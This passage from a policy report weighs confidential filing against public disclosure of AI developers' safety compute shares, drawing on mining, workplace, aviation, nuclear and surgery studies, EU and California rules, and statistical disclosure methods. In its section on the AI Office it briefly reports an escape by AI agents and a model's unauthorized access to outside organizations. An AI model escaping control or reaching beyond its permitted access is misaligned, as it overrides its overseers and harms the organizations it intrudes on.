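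The mine study cannot show how publishing records compares with keeping them confidential, because the records were public all along. The companies it compares may also have differed in other ways. Congress passed the law three months after an explosion killed 29 miners at a mine with a publicly traded owner, and that disaster might have put similar companies under extra pressure even without the law. Still, the study is good evidence that where a figure appears can matter a great deal. If a publicly traded AI developer's annual report included the share of resources spent on safety, the figure would reach investors who would never look for it on a safety page.

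Workplace-safety officials got even larger effects by publicizing only the worst cases. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety rules, began sending local news outlets a press release whenever a fine exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces fined slightly more than this cutoff are probably much like those fined slightly less, except that they are more likely to appear in the news. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this similarity to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby.

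*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The effect appeared only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad publicity in negotiations.

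Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubted that the effect would last. He also noted in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* that a company with a hundred small violations would escape publicity if none carried a big enough fine. The study measures fear of officially confirmed bad news, whereas a low safety share would not break any rule. The study still suggests another way to use confidential filings. Officials could keep most figures private but name a developer that falls below a set level.

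OSHA's inspection results were already searchable online, so this study, like the one on mines, tests the effect of drawing attention to information more than the effect of making it available. The water studies come closest to testing a switch from confidential to public reporting, but even in those cases, suppliers already had to notify customers of individual violations. Together, these studies show fairly convincingly that organizations respond when information becomes hard to miss. They provide much less evidence about the effect of publishing a figure that few people read.

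### Confidentiality and candor

The best-known argument for confidentiality comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain a few weeks earlier because of the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned the other airlines.

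The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish them, but it has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system has received around two million reports.

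NASA publishes many of these reports after removing identifying details. This hides who made the mistake because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But a detailed account of an incident at one of five AI developers would often identify the company even without its name.

Denmark comes closer to a before-and-after test. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports under the country's freedom-of-information law. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for what they disclosed. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before.

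An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but several things changed at once. Controllers might have come forward mainly because they no longer feared punishment, or because the law now required them to. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer. The Danish figures are decent evidence that people disclose more under a set of changes that includes confidentiality, but weak evidence about the effect of confidentiality alone.

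After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years to interview workers, watch them work and grade the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, on the theory that workers and managers would be less frank if their comments could appear in a newspaper.

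But the grades are known within the industry. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how chief executives learned one another's grades at an annual meeting, where a poor grade was a serious embarrassment. The industry's insurer has also used the grades to set premiums. So INPO hides its findings from the public but shows some of them to the companies' peers. An AI developer worried about trade secrets would want almost the reverse. Nuclear companies could accept this arrangement because most were regional monopolies at the time, and an accident at one plant would have hurt them all.

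Plants became more reliable in the decades after INPO began its visits, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The evidence that peer review caused this is weak, because every American operator joined, so there is no comparison group. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and plants gained experience.

Private criticism sometimes failed, too. INPO had repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant kept running until 1987, when the commission learned that operators had been asleep in the control room and shut it down. INPO's confidential pressure worked much better after a public authority had acted. It sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and top executives left.

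In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted the argument about candor. It allowed the commission to withhold safety reports that INPO had provided voluntarily and a watchdog group had requested. The court was concerned that companies would volunteer less if officials published what they received. That prediction is sensible, but it relied on what the industry said it would do, and nobody had measured how much candor would fall.

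### How surgery ratings changed who got surgery

Publication can also lead organizations to improve their published results in ways that hurt people. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared patients in these states with patients elsewhere, using national records from Medicare, the government insurance program for older Americans. The study's strength is that it included people at risk of needing heart surgery whether or not they had it, since a study of operations alone would miss patients whom surgeons turned away.

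The researchers found that the ratings improved the matching of patients to hospitals, so that sicker patients were more likely to end up at hospitals suited to them. But hospitals also did fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the ratings did not cover, according to a summary from the University of Bristol. Overall, spending on care rose and health got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded in a 2002 version of the paper that the ratings had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

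A surgeon's published death rate can fall while more patients die. Suppose a surgeon sees 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% would die after surgery, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 15% would die with surgery and 25% without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about 3.3 of the 100 patients die, and the published rate is 3.3%. If the surgeon turns away the very sick, the published rate falls to 2%, but about 4.3 of the 100 die. Ratings usually adjust for how sick patients are, but surgeons can see risks that the adjustment misses.

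Private scores would give surgeons less reason to do this. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post that reviews the research, concludes that report cards affect patient selection and improve quality only when they are public. If so, publication causes both effects, and a regulator can't easily get the better quality without the patient selection. The Ontario researchers reduced this danger by sending their own nurses to collect the data and by excluding patients with a medical reason not to receive a treatment.

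### Which findings apply to AI developers

None of these studies measured what rivals learned from the data. Water suppliers had no rivals, and a hospital gains little from learning that a competitor has too many complications. The drop in mining productivity came from working more safely rather than from revealing secrets. These studies are therefore evidence about whether publication makes organizations more accountable, but competitive harm has to be judged from the economic and legal arguments.

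The evidence also comes mostly from cases where the organizations did not choose to publish. The Alliance, the Ontario researchers, Congress and OSHA decided what would be published, and many of the strongest responses came from organizations with bad results. Under a voluntary system, those organizations would be the most likely not to publish. The findings therefore support a rule requiring publication more than they support waiting for other developers to follow Anthropic's example.

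The small number of AI developers is another difficulty. The national water study could average over thousands of suppliers, but in one analysis of the Wisconsin data a single large hospital was enough to erase the gap between public and private reports. With five or six frontier developers, an average would not predict how a particular one would respond, and the largest developer's response might matter more than all the others' combined. It would also be very hard to tell afterwards whether a publication rule had worked.

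However, Johnson's finding about unions has a rough parallel in AI. Developers compete for skilled researchers, which gives those researchers the kind of leverage that made bad publicity effective in unionized areas.

The biggest difference is that hospitals and water suppliers report outcomes, while an AI developer would be reporting an input. The public benefits directly when a hospital cuts its death rate or a water supplier stops breaking the bacteria limit. If a developer raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 6% to 9%, the extra compute might go to valuable research or to jobs that nobody needed. People also know that a violation is bad because the limit is set by law, but no law or scientific consensus establishes whether 6% is too low. Publishing an input would probably work best where people can compare it with a promise the developer has made, such as OpenAI's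 20% pledge.

One advantage of reporting inputs is that a developer can't improve its safety share by avoiding difficult cases, the way surgeons did. It would be more likely to relabel ordinary work as safety work, and an assurer with a fixed definition could catch some of that. The surgeons' behavior is a better warning about publishing outcomes, such as how often a developer's models fail its own safety tests, because a developer that had to publish that number would have a reason to run easier tests.

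The evidence on candor supports the same conclusion. An incident report depends on someone admitting a mistake that others might never discover, so fear of publicity can stop it from being written. A safety share is calculated from job logs and accounts that exist anyway, and an assurer can check it against them without anyone having to admit a mistake. Confidentiality could still help with the judgments behind the figure. An engineer might be franker about whether a project is really safety work if only an official sees the answer, and a developer might explain a sudden fall in its share more honestly in private. Those explanations could stay confidential even if the yearly percentage were published.

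## What confidential filing with AI authorities has delivered

AI developers already file confidential safety documents in Europe and California, and some voluntarily share information with government institutes in the United States and Britain. None of these channels requires a developer to report how much of its compute, money or staff goes to safety. Confidential filing could be a good way to collect those figures, but there is little public evidence of how well it holds developers to account, because it is new and the public knows very little about what officials do with the documents they receive.

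### What developers file in Europe

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, while Meta has to show the AI Office that it complies by other means. The chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes two main documents that a developer must give the AI Office.

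The first, the Framework, covers the whole company and explains how the developer manages "systemic risk," meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must say when it will test a model during development, how much risk it will accept, what safeguards it would add as risk rises and who is responsible for all this. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk.

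The second, the Model Report, covers a particular model. The developer has to justify releasing it, describe its safeguards and their weaknesses, and provide all test results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five random samples of the model's behavior from each relevant test. The developer must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Suppose a developer that is new to the Code plans to release a model in the EU on June 1, 2027. Ignoring public holidays, these would be its deadlines:

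| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Developer approves its Framework | May 18 |
| AI Office gets the Framework | May 25 |
| AI Office gets the Model Report | June 1 |
| AI Office gets the Model Report, if it accepts a delay | June 22 |
| AI Office gets an updated Model Report | December 1 |

The AI Office accepts a delay only if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, and the developer must send an interim report in the meantime. The December update applies only if the model is still among the developer's most capable, and there are exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behavior haven't changed.

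The AI Office gets both documents without redactions, except for anything a national security law requires the developer to remove from the Model Report. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Office's staff to keep trade secrets confidential. Some reports of serious incidents also go to national authorities.

The public gets much less. A developer must publish summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. It doesn't have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The Code sets no deadline for the summaries, and the developer decides, at least at first, what is necessary and what is sensitive. The AI Office could compare a summary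 with the full text and object to a removal, but outsiders don't have the full text.

The Model Report also has to cover developments that change the overall risk from AI. The Code's examples include new architectures that use compute much more efficiently and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. A rival would learn far more from this information than from a yearly safety share. A developer that has agreed to give it to the AI Office can hardly argue that its safety share is too sensitive to file.

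### What the filings say about resources

Three provisions of the Code concern safety resources, but none requires a safety share.

The most specific requirement is that the Model Report describe the access "and other resources" that the developer gave its own evaluation teams and outside evaluators. According to METR, the Code expects evaluators to have adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release. The Code doesn't specify units, so one developer could report chip-hours while another wrote that its team had "priority access" to a cluster. This requirement also covers only testing, so if a developer doubled its testing budget and closed its interpretability team, this part of the report would show only an improvement. If the AI Office accepts a delay, it may not see this information until three weeks after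 release, because the interim report doesn't have to include it.

Under another provision, developers promise "appropriate" resources for managing systemic risk. Management must oversee the allocation of these resources, and the Framework must describe how the company assigns the related responsibilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, has a heading for the allocation of appropriate resources, so a developer that followed it would at least address the subject, though it could do so without giving a number.

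The third provision could produce real figures, because it requires developers to keep track of the "key decisions" in their management of systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to halve an alignment team's compute would arguably qualify. But the AI Office would have to know enough to ask, and there is no public sign that it has asked any developer about such a decision.

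The simplest way to get comparable figures would be to amend the Code to require a safety share, with a fixed definition, in the Model Report or the Framework. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years. Since the Code is voluntary, a developer that objected to the new requirement could withdraw, but it would then have to satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

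### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Besides demanding documents, the Commission can now test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office first used its powers on August 24, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Developers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), more than 30 developers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not publish the full list. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux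 développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies.

In October Virkkunen said that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting. It therefore asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

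This is the best evidence so far that the European system can do more than voluntary disclosure, because officials read what the companies had offered, decided it wasn't enough and were able to demand more. But the AI Office was following up on incidents that the press had already been covering for weeks. Nothing public suggests that a routine filing has alerted it to a problem outsiders didn't know about, which is what a confidentially reported safety share would need to do.

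On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also threatened stronger action, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. At the same briefing, the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). This information has little value as a trade secret, since customers can see which models they can use. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or a finding against any developer. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this doesn't show that it is unwilling to act.

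The AI Act may not cover the most worrying incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu argues that this may exempt a model that escapes during internal testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Code calls for developers to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but it can't extend the law. A developer might therefore have no duty to tell the AI Office how much it spends on controlling a powerful model that it never releases.

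### California's public and confidential reports

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their whole safety frameworks, apart from redactions, whereas the EU's Code requires at most a summary. Developers' confidential filings include risk summaries, which they must send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. These summaries cover companies' internal use of their own models, so California regularly receives information about unreleased models, which the AI Act might not cover.

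The exemption from the California Public Records Act covers these summaries, reports of critical safety incidents, and reports by employees whom the law protects as whistleblowers. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need the information. But it or the attorney general may pass the summaries and incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A legislator could therefore see a developer's filing that a journalist would not get through a records request.

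SB 53 doesn't require developers to devote a set share of their resources to safety, but it lets the state enforce a share that a developer commits to in its framework. As METR explains, a large developer must comply with its own published framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If a developer wrote into its framework that safety would get at least 5% of its R&D compute, the state could fine it for falling short. If OpenAI had made its 20% pledge in such a document, the state would have had grounds to ask for the numbers. The risk of fines also gives developers a good reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

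Nearly everything known so far about the confidential part of SB 53 comes from the statute. The Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have said how many summaries it has received, whether any raised concerns or what it did in response. Its annual reports, due from January 2027, will cover incidents and omit companies' names. The office usually prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and it is unclear how many of its staff could spot a weak assessment of an AI model.

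### Voluntary sharing and the secret federal review

The American and British institutes have shown that private sharing can get technical problems fixed. In August 2024 the US institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A year later, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. The UK institute tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse.

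OpenAI had every reason to want those flaws found and fixed quietly. A low share of resources devoted to safety is different because it may be what the company's leaders intended. An institute that learned of it could offer advice but could not order a change, and it might lose access to future models if it complained publicly. The agreements therefore support confidential sharing of vulnerabilities more than of resource figures.

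The US government has since moved toward more secrecy. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing frontier models, under which developers would voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the White House intends to keep the framework secret, and the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

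De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments have good reason to review models with advanced hacking abilities before release, but objects that outsiders can't tell what triggers a review, what happens if it runs past 30 days or how a developer can appeal. In the two months after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. About 100 organizations have early access to models, but the government hasn't published how it chose them. These events show that secrecy can also make it hard to judge whether officials have done too much, whereas critics of confidential regulation usually worry that they will do too little.

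The government could publish the rules and keep the findings secret, as it has long done with export controls. Companies can look up the encryption strength or chip performance that requires a license, while the government's assessment methods stay classified. A regulator that collected safety shares could likewise publish its definitions and questions but not the answers.

The federal government came closer to collecting resource figures under an earlier order. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training, ownership of model weights and safety test results. The order left the exact contents of the reports to later rules (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed such a rule, and wrote that the government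 needed information about companies' "cybersecurity resources and practices." That information would have covered one part of safety spending. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

Three proposals in Congress, which the news site Transformer described in early December 2026, would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department much stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would all set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is known to require a safety share. The SAFE AI Act comes closest in practice, because it would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Officials enforcing such a limit would probably want to know how a developer divides its compute, and evaluators on site could check the records without waiting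 for a filing.

### Giving different readers different information

Researchers who have studied disclosure by AI developers mostly reject a choice between publishing everything and telling only the government. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, divide information into three categories: how a developer builds and deploys its models, what risks they pose, and what measures could reduce those risks. The first category, which includes compute and training methods, would go only to the government. The other two would also go to other developers and independent experts. To discourage free-riding, a developer would receive others' information only if it contributed its own.

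They don't say where safety resources belong, and they admit that the categories overlap. An alignment technique, for example, can both reduce risk and improve a model. Applying their reasoning to safety resources gives something like this:

| Information | Category | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute, in chip-hours | Development | Government |
| Compute for each research project | Mostly development | Government |
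| Yearly safety share | Arguably risk reduction | Government, other developers and experts |
| Who reviews a release decision, and how | Risk reduction | Government, other developers and experts |

The third row is a matter of judgment. A safety share describes what a developer does about risk, but a frequent and precise series of shares could reveal when the developer starts a training run, which would move the series into the first category.

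The scheme is a compromise between confidential filing and public disclosure, because independent experts and rival developers would see the figures but the general public would not. The experts could criticize a regulator that ignored a bad figure, at least in private. The figures would also help rivals check each other's promises, but customers and job applicants would not benefit.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, favors more publication. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to be open with the public about how they manage risk, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their own governments. Belfield applies the test for public disclosure to what a company could share before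 it trains a model.

Belfield finds strong arguments both for and against publishing how much compute a company expects to use. The figure would help people predict how capable the model will be, but would also give rivals information about the company's costs. The case for publishing what resources the company gives evaluators is much clearer. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to consider this information sensitive, because they already include it in the documents they publish after training. If a company announced in advance that outside testers would have four weeks and a certain amount of compute, anyone could check later whether they got it.

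That argument covers only testing, but it suggests that a developer can publish at least part of its safety resources with little downside. Belfield also notes that a reader with several figures can check them against each other. A regulator that knew a developer's total compute, staff numbers and training dates could tell whether a reported safety share was plausible. This is an advantage of confidential filing, since the public is unlikely to get all those figures.

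*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, describes a voluntary agreement among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the agreement has no category for safety resources. So far they have shared only with each other, although the forum is exploring ways to include governments.

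The forum, whose members would benefit from light reporting rules, argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe them. As with incident reports, its argument is reasonable for a newly discovered flaw, which a company could keep to itself, but weaker for the share of resources a company spends on safety.

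The forum also points out that requiring companies to report something doesn't give officials the capacity to respond, a point that applies to any filing system.

### Objections to telling only a regulator

Unlike the public, a regulator can make every developer use the same definition, ask for the records behind a suspicious number, and compare companies that would never publish their figures. But it can do these things only if it has enough skilled staff and uses them.

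Before enforcement began, the leaders of the Code's drafting said that the AI Office had good staff but too few of them, and that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. They had written the Code's safety and security chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, and warned that the rules might soon cover hundreds of models.

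A safety share takes much less time to read than a Model Report. If ten developers each filed one page a quarter, they would produce 40 pages a year, which one analyst could read. Checking the figures would take more work, but developers could pay for it. Illinois already plans to charge large developers part of the cost of administering its AI law, starting in 2027.

A regulator that collects every developer's compute records also becomes an attractive target for spies and hackers. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different information to different agencies, so that one breach would not expose everything. A regulator could also hold only the totals and safety shares, and send inspectors to read the project breakdowns at the developer's offices. If hackers then stole the regulator's files, rivals would learn the developers' total compute but not which research looked promising. Illinois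 allows a similar arrangement for its auditors, who may have to review documents on site and accept limits on copying.

A regulator may also come to see safety the way the companies it regulates do. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms still depend partly on developers' own criteria. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices. Developers would have to make their choices visible but wouldn't have to choose a particular answer. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies. That would give officials better access, but they would still need their own view of what to look for.

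Hiring more experts could make this problem worse. The Code's drafters admired the UK institute for recruiting people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and such people may hope to return to the industry. Waiting periods before they can go back would help but would also make recruitment harder. An easier safeguard is to publish the blank filing form and its definitions. If the form let developers count customer-service filters as safety research, outside researchers could object without seeing anyone's figures. Some could also get confidential access to the filings, as Kolt and colleagues propose, and tell legislators if they thought the regulator was too lenient.

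The hardest problem to solve is a regulator that sees a bad figure and does nothing. No law sets a minimum share of resources that developers must devote to safety, so an official could accept a vague explanation for a sharp fall in that share without breaking a rule, and nobody outside the regulator and the developer would know.

A law could, for example, require the regulator to demand a written explanation within 30 days if a developer's share fell by more than a third in a year, or below a level the developer had promised publicly. The regulator would then have to send the figure, the explanation and its own view to a committee of legislators. California's law already allows officials to pass filings to the legislature, so making this compulsory would be a fairly small change. De Mooy mentions a bill in Congress that would similarly require the Commerce Department to notify congressional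 leaders of serious incidents.

Legislators would still rely on the regulator for information, so someone should check the regulator too. The US Government Accountability Office and the European Court of Auditors already examine public bodies' performance. Either could look at a sample of filings each year and publish how many arrived late, how many the regulator questioned and how many required reports it failed to send. De Mooy suggests further penalties for the federal review if officials stop reporting. Officials would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if the lapses continued, the program would end unless Congress renewed it.

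Finally, the law could make each yearly share public after two years unless the developer showed that publication would cause a specific harm. That would be too late to help anyone respond to a sudden cut, but it would make ignoring one riskier for the regulator, because officials would know that the public would eventually see the same figures.

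## Publishing pooled figures for a handful of companies

A regulator that receives confidential filings could publish one figure for all developers combined, such as their average safety share. Statistical offices publish figures like this for many industries without revealing any one company's contribution. But their methods work best with dozens or hundreds of companies, and there are only five or six frontier developers. With so few, a pooled figure can help rivals work out each other's numbers, while the public learns little from it about which developer neglects safety.

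### How a rival can work backward from a total

Suppose a region has only two mining companies, and a statistical office publishes their exact combined turnover. Each company can subtract its own turnover from the total to find the other's. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why statistical offices normally want a published figure to cover at least three companies.

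Pooling three companies' figures keeps each one confidential only if no two of the companies cooperate, because two that share their figures can subtract them from the total to find the third's. In a larger group, all the contributors but one can do the same. Even without cooperation, an adviser who works for all but one of the companies can do this subtraction, and so can anyone else if those companies publish their own figures. If three of four AI developers published their safety compute, for example, a pooled total would reveal the fourth's.

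A total can also reveal the approximate figure of a company that is much bigger than the rest. To prevent this, Hundepool and colleagues recommend the *p% rule*, which treats a total as unsafe to publish if the second-largest contributor can subtract its own figure and estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p%.

Call the total *X* and the two largest contributions *x*₁ and *x*₂. The second-largest company knows that *x*₁ is at most *X* − *x*₂. This upper bound is too high by *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂, the sum of all the smaller contributions. The total is therefore unsafe if that sum is less than p% of *x*₁. No other contributor acting alone can estimate anyone's figure proportionally more closely, so a total that passes this test is safe from the others too.

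Here are two cases with p = 15, in millions of chip-hours of safety work:

| Contributions | Second-largest company's estimate of the largest | Too high by | As a share of the largest | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 30 | 75% | Yes |
| 80, 15, 3, 1, 1 | 100 − 15 = 85 | 5 | 6.25% | No |

If the largest company in the second case agreed to publication, the office would have to protect the second-largest company, at 15, instead. The largest company could subtract its own 80 from the total and conclude that the second-largest is at 20 or less. That estimate is 33% too high, so the total would pass.

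Frontier developers would be harder to protect than the first case suggests, because they already know something about each other. Suppose the company at 30 can estimate the combined figure for the three smallest companies to within 10%. Their combined figure is 30, so the estimate is off by at most 3. The company can then work out the largest company's figure to within 3, which is 7.5% of 40, so the total is no longer safe to publish. Epoch AI's public estimates of developers' computing power are too rough for this today, but they could improve.

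A regulator also has to consider whether readers could work out one company's figure by subtracting one total from another. If the AI Office published safety compute for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta combined, and then for the four of them that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, the difference would be Meta's figure.

Hundepool and colleagues add that offices must keep p secret. In the first case, the company at 30 knows only that the largest company is at 70 or less. If it also knew that the office had used p = 15, it would know that the smaller contributions come to at least 15% of the largest, which lowers that limit to 61. A regulator that published its method would have to leave out p.

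*Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) measured how much an average salary tells one participant about another's pay. The average removed less than 5% of the participant's uncertainty if at least five other people had also contributed, and getting this below 1% took 24 others. For companies, five others plus the one snooping and its target would make seven, which is more than the number of frontier developers. The calculation assumes that everyone's figure comes from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a group in which one company is much larger than the rest. Pooled figures also reveal more when they are published repeatedly.

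A second average over an overlapping group leaked more information, and the leak was smallest when half the group had changed. A regulator can't replace half of the frontier developers, and small changes in the group are especially revealing. If five developers average 6%, their shares total 30%. If one leaves and the other four average 5%, their shares total 20%. Unless those four have changed their shares, the developer that left had a share of 10%.

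### What an average hides from the public

Suppose four developers have safety shares of 12%, 6%, 2% and 0%. The average is 5%, which seems respectable, and nobody outside the regulator can tell from it that one developer does no safety work. Outsiders who know only the average will probably credit every developer with about 5%, which is too high for the last developer and too low for the first. The average would also stay the same if the first developer cut its share to 8% and the last raised its share to 4%.

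Statisticians applying the p% rule at p = 15 would have no objection to publishing this average. The four shares add up to 20%, so the developer at 6% can work out that the highest share is at most 14%, a limit about 17% above the true figure. The rule restricts how closely companies can estimate each other's figures and isn't designed to help the public judge the companies.

The average also depends on how the developers are weighted. If the four developers, in the same order, use 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of R&D compute, 7% of the group's compute goes to safety. If they use 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, the share is 3%. A regulator would need to say how it had weighted the average.

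Other statistics would show more of the spread:

| Published statistic | Result for 12%, 6%, 2% and 0% | What the public learns | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5% | The general level | Little, if the total is safe |
| Median | 4% | The middle of the group | One developer's exact share if the number of developers is odd |
| Range | 0% to 12% | How far apart the extremes are | Two exact shares, without names |
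| Minimum | 0% | How bad the worst case is | One exact share, without a name |
| Unnamed individual values | 0%, 2%, 6%, 12% | Everything except who is who | Every exact share, without names |
| Number of developers in each band | Two below 5%, one from 5% to 10%, one above 10% | Roughly how many are low | No exact shares |

The median is a poor choice for accountability, because the lowest developer could be anywhere from 0% to 2% without changing it. The minimum is much better, since a legislator considering a legal floor mainly needs to know how low developers go.

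A published minimum of 0% would also push developers that do better to publish their own shares, since that is the easiest way to show that they aren't the one at zero. If three of the four did so, everyone would know that the fourth was at zero. Economic models predict this unravelling, but here the regulator would have started it by announcing bad news about an unnamed company. It can happen only if the rules let developers publish their own figures.

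Leaving names off a list of values gives developers less anonymity than it appears to. Anthropic has published an estimate of about 6%, so readers would probably match a 6% on the list to Anthropic, leaving only three developers to identify. Rivals who hire each other's staff could probably guess the rest. Publishing the number of developers in each band avoids this and still shows that two of the four are below 5%. This seems the best compromise for a group this small, though a developer could fall from 4% to zero without leaving its band.

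### Private-fund statistics

The SEC, the American markets regulator, has run a system like this for more than a decade. Investment advisers that manage at least $150 million in private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, must file the confidential Form PF. According to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026), only authorized staff can see the filings, and the agency shares them with the Federal Reserve and other financial regulators under confidentiality agreements.

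The public gets a quarterly report with more than 140 tables. Staff combine and round the figures and put three asterisks in place of any that could still expose an adviser. The data are typically at least six months old when the report comes out.

The SEC does much more with the individual filings than with the published totals. Its staff look for funds with unusual numbers, contact advisers about likely errors and use the filings to decide whom to examine. In 2018 it announced settlements with 13 advisers that had repeatedly failed to file. Pooling reduces accountability less when an official with enforcement powers reads the original filings. An AI regulator could do less with the originals because there is no legal minimum for safety shares.

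The bigger difference is that the SEC pools data on far more entities. Its statistics for the second quarter of 2025 covered 54,206 funds, and even the smallest category, liquidity funds, had 73. The SEC can withhold a few cells and still publish a useful table, but a table about five AI developers could have most of its cells withheld.

The coverage of pooled statistics also depends on who has to file. Regulators have proposed raising the Form PF threshold to $1 billion, which would remove many smaller advisers from the data. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Supports Form PF Proposal to Raise Filing Thresholds, Recommends Tailored Improvements* endorses the change.

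### Boston's wage-gap study

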